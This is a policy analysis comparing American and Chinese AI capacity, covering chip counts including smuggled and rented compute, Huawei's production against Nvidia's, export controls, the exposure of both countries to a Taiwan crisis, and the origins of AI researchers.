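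Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since the exporter has to hide the destination and the importer has much less to fear. The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, and this estimate covers only one route. Some of these may be the chips missing from Megaspeed, whose data centres were in Malaysia.

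Smuggling also helps explain why Epoch's two counts gave China such different shares. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips and the output of the smaller Chinese chipmakers to the ownership count raises China's share from 5% to about 9%, close to the 10% in the customs count. Epoch has since included smuggled Nvidia chips in its ownership data, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), so the 5% figure is out of date.

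A large legal delivery could add about as much computing power to China as years of smuggling. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stored in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved imports on that scale.

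### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by running their programs over the internet at data centres in other countries. In April 2026 Epoch described this as generally legal under American export controls, but the American licensing rule of November 2026 has made it harder.

ChinaTalk's estimate of the total available to China includes rented chips. The shares below assume the same world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

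| Source of compute | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 5% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 5% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 14% |

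Excluding rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. Rented capacity raises its share to 14%. A companion article by Nick Corvino reached nearly the same total by estimating the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. ChinaTalk is still confident only that its number is within a factor of ten.

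Rented capacity is the least certain part. ChinaTalk added up known projects and then allowed for unreported ones. The largest known project may be a cluster involving ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a limit on what Chinese companies could be renting, not an estimate of what they do rent.

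ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use much of this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader objected that the delay is a minor problem and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger one. The reader is probably right about the delay, because the heaviest traffic during training moves between chips in the same data centre, and it matters little if progress reports reach engineers in Beijing a fraction of a second later.

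Chinese companies can often rent better chips than they could buy at home, but they can lose access overnight if the provider ends the contract or the US government forbids it. Rented chips that belong to an American company still count as American-owned, so adding what each country owns to what each country uses would count them twice.

American developers also rent most of their compute, but mainly from other American companies. Anthropic gets much of its capacity from Amazon and Google. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

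Much of the American total has little to do with frontier models. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google rents a large part of its chips to other companies. Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and ads people see on Instagram.

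China might reduce its disadvantage by pooling its chips for a single project. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists this among the objections to relying on the American compute advantage, which he puts at nine to one. But all the chips that ChinaTalk counts inside China would provide only slightly more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Pooling them would give China one developer on OpenAI's scale and leave almost nothing for anyone else.

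Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, which matches the customs count. Dividing the ownership shares gives fourteen to one, even though the American share covers only five companies, because the Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips. If rented chips count as Chinese, the ratio is at most six to one. Seven to one is the best-supported ratio for chips located in each country.

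### Horinger and the largest American data centre

The difference is larger between individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity from satellite images, the cooling equipment on its buildings, company disclosures and the chips that Huawei had available. Epoch judges whether a building is operating by checking the images for signs that its cooling tower fans are turning.

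The first building at Horinger started up in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 the site had 81,000, at a cost of about $6.4 billion. If that is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the American site has nearly 1.2 million, more than the original ownership count for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, which would be about 12% of Colossus 2's present capacity.

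The size of a single site matters most for training, because the chips that train a model have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier when fast cables join them in one place. A country whose compute is split into small clusters will therefore find it harder to train a very large model than a country with the same amount in one cluster. China's own chips are spread among many developers, as Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

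### From rated speed to usable compute

Horinger's total of 81,000 H100-equivalents measures rated speed, which a chip reaches only when all its arithmetic units are busy. In practice, the units often wait for data. Software divides each calculation among them and schedules each fetch of numbers from memory. If it does this badly, a chip with a high rated speed will spend much of its time idle.

Huawei is well behind Nvidia in software. Nvidia's CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which dates from 2019. Developers complain that CANN has many bugs, crashes often and is poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their programs from CUDA.

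Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the two chip models that Epoch believes are in use at Horinger, has a rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic that is 76% of the H100's. In DeepSeek's tests, it delivered only about 60% of the H100's performance, so the rated speed overstated its relative performance by about a quarter. Applying the same correction to all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would remove about 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world total.

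That is a small correction to China's share, but a test of one chip does not show the problems that arise when thousands are connected. As of July 2025, Huawei's system for linking chips carried data at less than half the speed of Nvidia's, and many of the chips were defective. Many Chinese teams therefore used Huawei chips for inference and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei may have improved its software and its links since then. Nvidia won't repair smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

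Rated speed can also understate China's computing power for inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory, and memory often limits how quickly a model can answer users. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for this work. If each H20 could serve as many users as an H100, the standard count would understate these chips' value for inference by nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's entire original ownership figure of 1 million. A fair comparison would also rate American chips by their memory, so China's share would not necessarily double. But the shortage probably limits Chinese companies less in serving users than the headline shares suggest, and more in training the largest models.

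## Who can make advanced chips, and who can withhold them

China is short of compute because it cannot make enough advanced chips and other countries will not sell it the best ones. The United States can withhold those chips only with the help of firms and governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### From design software to finished chip

An AI chip contains tens of billions of tiny switches called transistors, too many for engineers to place by hand. Engineers write code describing what the circuit should do, and design software turns it into a layout and checks it for errors before manufacture. American companies hold more of the advantage in design than in any other step of chipmaking. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany sell most of the design software.

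The foundry then prints the layout onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. In ASML's EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss guide the light onto a mask that carries the pattern, and from there onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes wherever light strikes it. Each machine has over 100,000 components, according to Tricontinental (2026), a research institute critical of the American controls. ASML develops the light source in San Diego, which helps the US government claim legal authority over a Dutch product.

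Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist. After printing, other machines etch away unwanted material, deposit new layers and look for defects. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan to supply these machines, and this is the part of physical production where the United States is strongest. Still, more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

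Foundries name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (nm). The names no longer match any real measurement, but a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area. Taiwan has over 78% of the world's foundry market, according to the Taiwanese government's book *Taiwan at the Core* (2026). The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) puts the American share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at zero in 2022, before TSMC opened its first factory in Arizona.

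SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no EUV machines. It prints 7 nm chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. Their light has too long a wavelength to print the finest lines in one pass, so SMIC splits each fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. TSMC's capacity below 7 nm is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nm, according to Goujon and colleagues, and TSMC is already moving most of its advanced production to 2 nm and below.

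High-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts as ordinary memory chips, which the maker thins, stacks and joins with tiny vertical wires. The two South Korean firms and Micron control the world market. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only two to three years behind in ordinary memory, and has raised its share of world capacity from 10% to over 16% since 2024. But it is just beginning to mass-produce HBM, and Goujon and colleagues call its HBM plans unproven.

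TSMC also leads in packaging, although China is better placed at this step than at the others. Chinese firms learned the trade over decades of packaging chips for foreign chipmakers, and they can still import most of the machines for bonding one chip on top of another. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year, according to Epoch AI.

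China is also strong in older kinds of chips, making 40% of the world's supply in 2025, up from 32% in 2023. These chips manage power and control motors in cars and robots, though they cannot train a frontier model. A single humanoid robot may need about a thousand of them.

### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a fair guide to what China can make for itself. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, except for the compute per chip, which is calculated from the two rows above it.

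| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute produced in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average compute per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process for 2026 | 113 million | 224 million |
| Compute produced in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

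Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it would be only 6% even using the Epoch estimates most favorable to Huawei.

SMIC's process makes large chips especially hard to produce. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If a wafer has an average of D defects per square millimetre, the chance that a chip of area A has none is e^(−AD). Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. If 70% of those work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect rate. Huawei has shrunk the two pieces of silicon that do the calculating in its main AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in Epoch's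 example, the smaller size would raise the share of working pieces from 18% to 35%.

Memory limits Huawei's production even more than logic does. Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make enough logic for at least 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, and for over 6 million if its yields are good and it devotes half its 7 nm capacity to them. But high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them with a cheaper and slower kind of memory. Another 510,000 would use foreign HBM that Chinese firms either stockpiled before the American ban or smuggled in afterwards, and only 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

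Epoch bases its 2028 forecast on industry estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch estimates how much working memory these wafers will yield, adds a small amount from a second Chinese maker, and assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's supply. Dividing Huawei's memory by the amount each chip needs gives about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

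That 1% leaves out the smuggled HBM and the cheaper memory that go into most of Huawei's chips in 2026. Huawei's published plans to 2029 do not rely on the cheaper memory, but a shortage of HBM could lead it to change them. Even if Huawei smuggled in more than $40 billion of HBM in 2028, ten times its domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Memory speed matters a great deal for serving users, and Huawei does somewhat better when Epoch counts that instead of arithmetic, with a share of 3.2% in 2028.

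More Chinese memory will only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China can make for Huawei in 2026, and Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from about three times to nine. In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

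After that, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, so that more transistors fit into the same area without finer printing. It reports good results in a phone chip. A large AI chip is much harder to stack because it runs far hotter and is more likely to have a defect in one of its layers. Huawei's first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own.

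Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. These numbers make Huawei's system look better than it is, because any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system have to share links. Software is another problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

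### How the controls grew

On 7 October 2022 the United States began to require licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and to export machines to Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory chips. It also barred Americans from helping those factories. American toolmakers lost sales at once. If the controls had applied only to American firms, ASML and Tokyo Electron could have gone on supplying many of the same customers, and the business would have moved abroad rather than stopped.

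Washington therefore spent the following months negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and reached an agreement with both in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September, though neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when it let ASML's export licence lapse under American pressure.

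Japan and the Netherlands had their own security concerns about China, but the United States could also put legal pressure on them. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or components, including nearly all chipmaking equipment. When it extended the rule to more foreign machines in December 2024, it exempted countries with similar controls, including these two. South Korea got no exemption, and the ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China applied to Samsung and SK Hynix from the start.

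Enforcement has been uneven. TSMC made chips that ended up with Huawei, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes this to a lack of basic customer checks. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo, and estimates their value at about $500 million.

### The terms for selling H200s

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about six times as fast as the H20. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Before then, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence for such a chip. The rule replaced that presumption with a decision on each case, provided that the application meets several conditions:

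- The chip was already on sale in the United States and falls below two limits, one on processing performance and one on memory speed.
- The total computing power of that product sent to China stays at or below half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- Sales to China do not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- The buyer is not a military user and screens anyone who would use the chips remotely.
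- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, on American soil.

The limit on processing performance is 21,000. Processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800. A B200 is roughly two and a half times as fast and comes to nearly 40,000, so Nvidia's newer generation is still barred.

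The condition on foundry capacity poorly matches the main bottleneck, because memory has been the scarcest component since 2025 and foundries do not make it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests checking the effect on American supply by converting exports into the logic wafers, packaging and memory they use. If H200s for China took scarce memory, American buyers would have to rely on the separate promise not to delay their orders.

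The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume they will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, or when a seller ships them to China from a third country. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of similar chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The laboratory has to test H200s in the United States, so those made in Taiwan must pass through American customs on their way to China, and Washington can collect the duty then.

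The official argument for these sales is that they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the words of Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. A Chinese developer who buys Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them, and Huawei loses a sale. But within days of the December announcement, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 while Nvidia's shipments stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Under the January cap, that many could be delivered only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million.

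The November 2026 rule on rented compute closed much of the route through South-East Asia. In August 2026, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would force allies to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories or supplying spare parts for them. Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines would degrade and eventually fail without this support.

### Whether controls preserve the lead

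The case for export controls depends on four claims: more compute produces more capable models, China cannot make enough chips of its own, America's allies will keep withholding what China lacks, and cutting China off does not push it to replace foreign technology sooner. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cited Huawei's weakness to argue against loosening the controls after the H200 decision.

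The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Why America Wins* that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". Some Chinese developers agree. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States lay mainly in compute. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese companies were stuck at tens of billions.

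The record since 2022 only partly supports this claim. American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Yet Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls.

The United States' large advantage in compute has so far produced a lead over China of only months. Data centres take time to build and models take time to train, so the spending of 2025 should show up in the models of 2026, and the gap did widen late that year. Chinese developers also relied partly on distillation and rented American chips, and Washington is now trying to cut off both. RAND adds that the compute advantage matters less for benchmark scores than for how widely a country can use AI.

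The evidence that China cannot make enough chips is much stronger, at least until 2028. Predictions about Chinese chipmaking have failed before. According to Tricontinental, American policy rested on the belief that China could not get below 7 nm without EUV, but SMIC reached 7 nm without it and is now working on denser versions. Epoch's forecast allows for further progress of this kind and still leaves Huawei far behind. Its 2028 figures would have to be off by a factor of more than twenty for Huawei to match Nvidia using only Chinese memory. The outlook is much less certain after 2030, when Huawei plans to stack logic in its AI chips.

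Allied support is less secure. The controls already have gaps that favour allied companies. For example, Washington restricts Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical holes in stacked chips, while Tokyo Electron can still sell its own to China. Tighter American controls could also bring allied firms new business. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in chip sales between the United States and China, and estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. Long argues that such losses would also leave American chipmakers with less money for research. The present controls are far narrower, but they still give allies an incentive to keep selling to China.

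The United States can press its allies to follow its export controls because their machines contain American technology, and this has worked so far. But a threat that Washington has to renew with each new rule is weaker than an agreement, and the MATCH Act would hardly be necessary if the Dutch and Japanese governments were willing to go as far by themselves. Washington has also wavered, letting Nvidia resume some sales to China in 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets, SemiAnalysis reports. China can therefore use its control over these supplies to get American controls loosened, even if no ally changes its position.

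The last claim, that denial does not speed up substitution, is probably false. In the seven quarters after the spring of 2024, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year. Naura, the biggest of them, overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA in China. Foreign firms still had about three quarters of the Chinese market, but Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was trying to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain in the face of the controls. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) likewise says that Chinese policymakers have good reason to continue.

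Withholding chips may also have changed how Chinese developers build software. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese researchers also turned towards methods that need less compute. This is a correlation, and popular Chinese models released in the same years would have attracted developers anyway. But the differences were largest around the chip controls, which is consistent with an effect.

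Defenders of the controls can answer that China would have pursued self-sufficiency regardless, since its Made in China 2025 programme, which included chips, dates from 2015. The H200 provides a rough test of this. When Washington offered China these better chips, Beijing held most of them back and left more of the market to Huawei. By September 2026 Chinese regulators were considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Selling to China does not stop substitution if Beijing has already decided on it, though earlier controls may well have persuaded Beijing to do so.

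The case for restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China is stronger than the case for restricting sales of chips. Refusing to sell China chips gives Huawei more customers, whose money and feedback help it improve, while refusing to sell machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Machine controls also bring Chinese toolmakers more customers, but Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The controls can preserve the lead as long as China replaces foreign technology more slowly than Nvidia and TSMC improve theirs, which on Epoch's figures will be the case until about 2030.

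### What a Taiwan crisis would do

The American advantage in chips depends on Taiwan, which China claims as its own. The island supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, as of January 2026, according to the consultancy Chmura. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there. OpenAI also went to Taiwan's TSMC for its first custom chip.

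Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in the supply of chips. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

The tables matter because most buyers of chips get them inside other products. Suppose a carmaker buys $20 of electronics for every $100 of cars it sells, and the electronics firm buys $30 of chips for every $100 of its own sales. Each $100 of cars then contains $6 of chips, although the carmaker has bought none directly. Repeating this calculation across every industry shows how much of a country's output would be at risk if the supply of chips stopped.

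Trade figures for chips alone miss the chips that arrive inside other goods. In 2024 the United States used about $156 billion of chips but imported only about $40 billion of them directly, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*. About $50 billion more entered the country inside phones, computers and other products. China's exposure is probably higher because it assembles so many of those products. American export controls cover advanced AI chips but not most of the phone and car chips that Chinese factories buy from Taiwan.

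A war over Taiwan would cut China's output by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%, according to an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026). China again loses more, but the ratio, 1.7, is smaller than the earlier one. The two ratios do not conflict, because this estimate includes the collapse of trade and shipping as well as the loss of chips. A serious disruption in the supply of Taiwanese chips could raise the price of logic chips by 59% for American buyers, according to ITIF.

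Epoch's ratio covers whole economies, but in AI the exposure is reversed, and the United States is more exposed than China. Nvidia, Google and Amazon would lose nearly all their new AI chips, whereas Huawei now gets most of its logic chips from SMIC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay from an online forum, argues that a war would damage Chinese chip production less than Taiwanese, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the factories. SMIC's production would also decline if foreign suppliers cut off spare parts, but probably more slowly.

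Even so, a war would not quickly give China more compute than the United States. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone was on course to add 23 million in 2026. If 72% of the total is in the United States and 10% in China, the United States will start 2027 with at least 30 million and China with at least 4 million. If Taiwan then stopped producing chips and China added 1 million a year, the American advantage would fall from about seven to one to a little over four to one after three years, ignoring chips that wear out. The more immediate damage would be to American companies and investors, who have planned for the supply of chips to keep growing fast.

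Taiwan's importance to both sides has long encouraged the idea of a "silicon shield", the hope that China will not attack an island whose chips it needs. Lawfare suggests that the American controls may be weakening that protection by cutting China off from the most advanced chips. Epoch's estimate indicates that much of it remains, since China still has more to lose overall. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that machines made by the Dutch company ASML could help prevent a war, presumably because captured factories would be of little use without ASML's parts and engineers. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing's wish for unification is much older than the AI boom and does not depend on any economic benefit. If so, neither Taiwan's chips nor ASML's machines can be relied on to prevent an attack.

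The United States is trying to reduce this dependence by making more chips at home. President Trump has said he expects the country to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, mainly because of TSMC's expansion in Arizona. The Council doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of workers and water. Until they do, the United States depends on Taiwan for its new AI chips and must help preserve peace there to maintain its lead.

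## Where the researchers are trained and where they work

The United States depends on other countries for researchers as well as chips. In 2019, only about a fifth of leading AI researchers had earned their first degree in the United States, but nearly three fifths worked there. The largest group of those who had moved there came from China. Many more of China's graduates now stay in China, and far fewer researchers move to the United States.

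### How analysts count researchers

There is no register of AI researchers, so analysts count people whose names appear on papers, patents or models. The best-known count uses NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference. The 867 researchers who wrote them are used to represent roughly the top 20% of the field. A researcher's origin is defined as the country of their first degree, so someone born in Shanghai who went to college in California counts as American.

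MacroPolo avoids citation counts because survey articles attract too many citations and groups of authors can inflate their totals by citing one another. Studies based on citations tend to give China a substantially larger share of AI research. Counting researchers per head shows how much a country specialises in AI, but it favours small countries. Switzerland ranks first, with about 110 researchers per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. It has only about 10,000 researchers in total.

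Migration studies usually infer moves from publications. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), which is not limited to AI, looks for years when a graduate published more papers from foreign institutions than from American ones. Its main analysis covers only graduates with at least five publications, so it leaves out many who joined companies and stopped publishing.

All these measures miss engineers who do not publish, such as those who keep thousands of chips working through a long training run. The undercount is probably larger for American companies. Chan told Congress that they were sharing less of their most advanced research, while many Chinese developers still publish detailed reports. A researcher who leaves Stanford University for a secretive company nearby drops out of the conference count without leaving the country. Such moves may explain some of the fall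 in the American share of authors.

### Where leading researchers come from and where they go

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. India comes next with 50,460, followed by Germany with 48,520. The figures come from the data firm Zeki, which looks for people who have produced research, datasets or models.

The AI Index concludes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data leave out China. The research analytics firm Digital Science says China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. A total that large probably depends on a broad definition of a researcher.

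MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) includes China, but its data stop in 2022. The table combines its figures with workplace shares from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which takes them from the same surveys. The American share of first degrees comes from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and the figures for the top 2% come from ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025).

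| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |
| Top 2% only: first degree in China | 10% | 26% |
| Top 2% only: first degree in the United States | 35% | 28% |

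The margin of error for the wider group is seven percentage points, so the small drop in American first degrees could be due to chance, but the changes in where people work are too large to be explained that way.

The number of researchers in the United States rose even though their share fell, because the conference nearly doubled in size. Multiplying the number of papers by the average number of authors per paper in each sample gives about 3,200 authors at American institutions in 2019 and 5,200 in 2022, counting anyone with several papers more than once. The number at Chinese institutions rose from about 600 to 3,500.

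The share of leading AI researchers who took their first degrees in China has hardly changed since 2022. City AM, citing The Economist, puts it at half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025. But the proportion of these graduates working or studying in China rose from 37% in 2019 to nearly 70% by 2025. If these figures are right, Chinese graduates who had stayed in China made up about 35% of all NeurIPS authors in 2025, up from 11% in 2019. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who examined every paper the conference accepted in 2025, name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main centres of research.

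### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese laboratory that relies on home-grown staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, listed the 223 people who wrote the company's five research papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They found affiliation histories for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue that records the institutions on people's publications.

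Of those 201, 111 (55%) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls cannot deal with this kind of competition and that the United States can no longer assume that the best researchers will come and stay.

Some details are doubtful, because a catalogue like OpenAlex can merge people who share a name. The study places DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which seems unlikely for people building language models. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, but *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) finds no American or other Western laboratory in his career.

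Errors of this kind make home-grown researchers look well travelled, so the share who never left China may be higher than 55%. They also inflate publication counts, which weakens the study's claim that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than journalists had thought. On the other hand, OpenAlex would miss someone who took a master's degree in America but published nothing there. Not all the authors were researchers, either. The 197 credited on the paper on DeepSeek's V3 model include 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff.

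The Hoover Institution, which published the study, extended it in June 2026 to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been at an American institution, and most of them were now in China. People who had spent five or more years in the United States were no more likely to remain there than those who had stayed briefly.

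Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the team behind DeepSeek's January 2025 model as entirely educated in China. Tech Buzz China says the same of the team's core researchers. By Hoover's count, only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had never had a foreign affiliation. This count is partly compatible with the other two claims, since a research visit abroad can create an affiliation without a degree.

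### Other Chinese laboratories

Tech Buzz China mapped ten Chinese laboratories in May 2026 and found that about 63% of the researchers it tracked had a Chinese school or university in their records. About 605 people completed AI doctorates in China in 2025, nearly eight times as many as in 2015. About 79% of China-trained PhDs stay in the country. Those who go abroad tend to return after seven to ten years, so many recent emigrants who look settled in America may still go back.

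The largest foreign influence on these laboratories is Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. Its former staff now run companies and university departments across China. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) finds that 16 of the 52 people on a February 2025 list of leading figures in Chinese AI had worked at Microsoft, most of them in Beijing. An American company thus helped to train much of China's AI leadership inside China.

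### Foreign-born researchers in American laboratories

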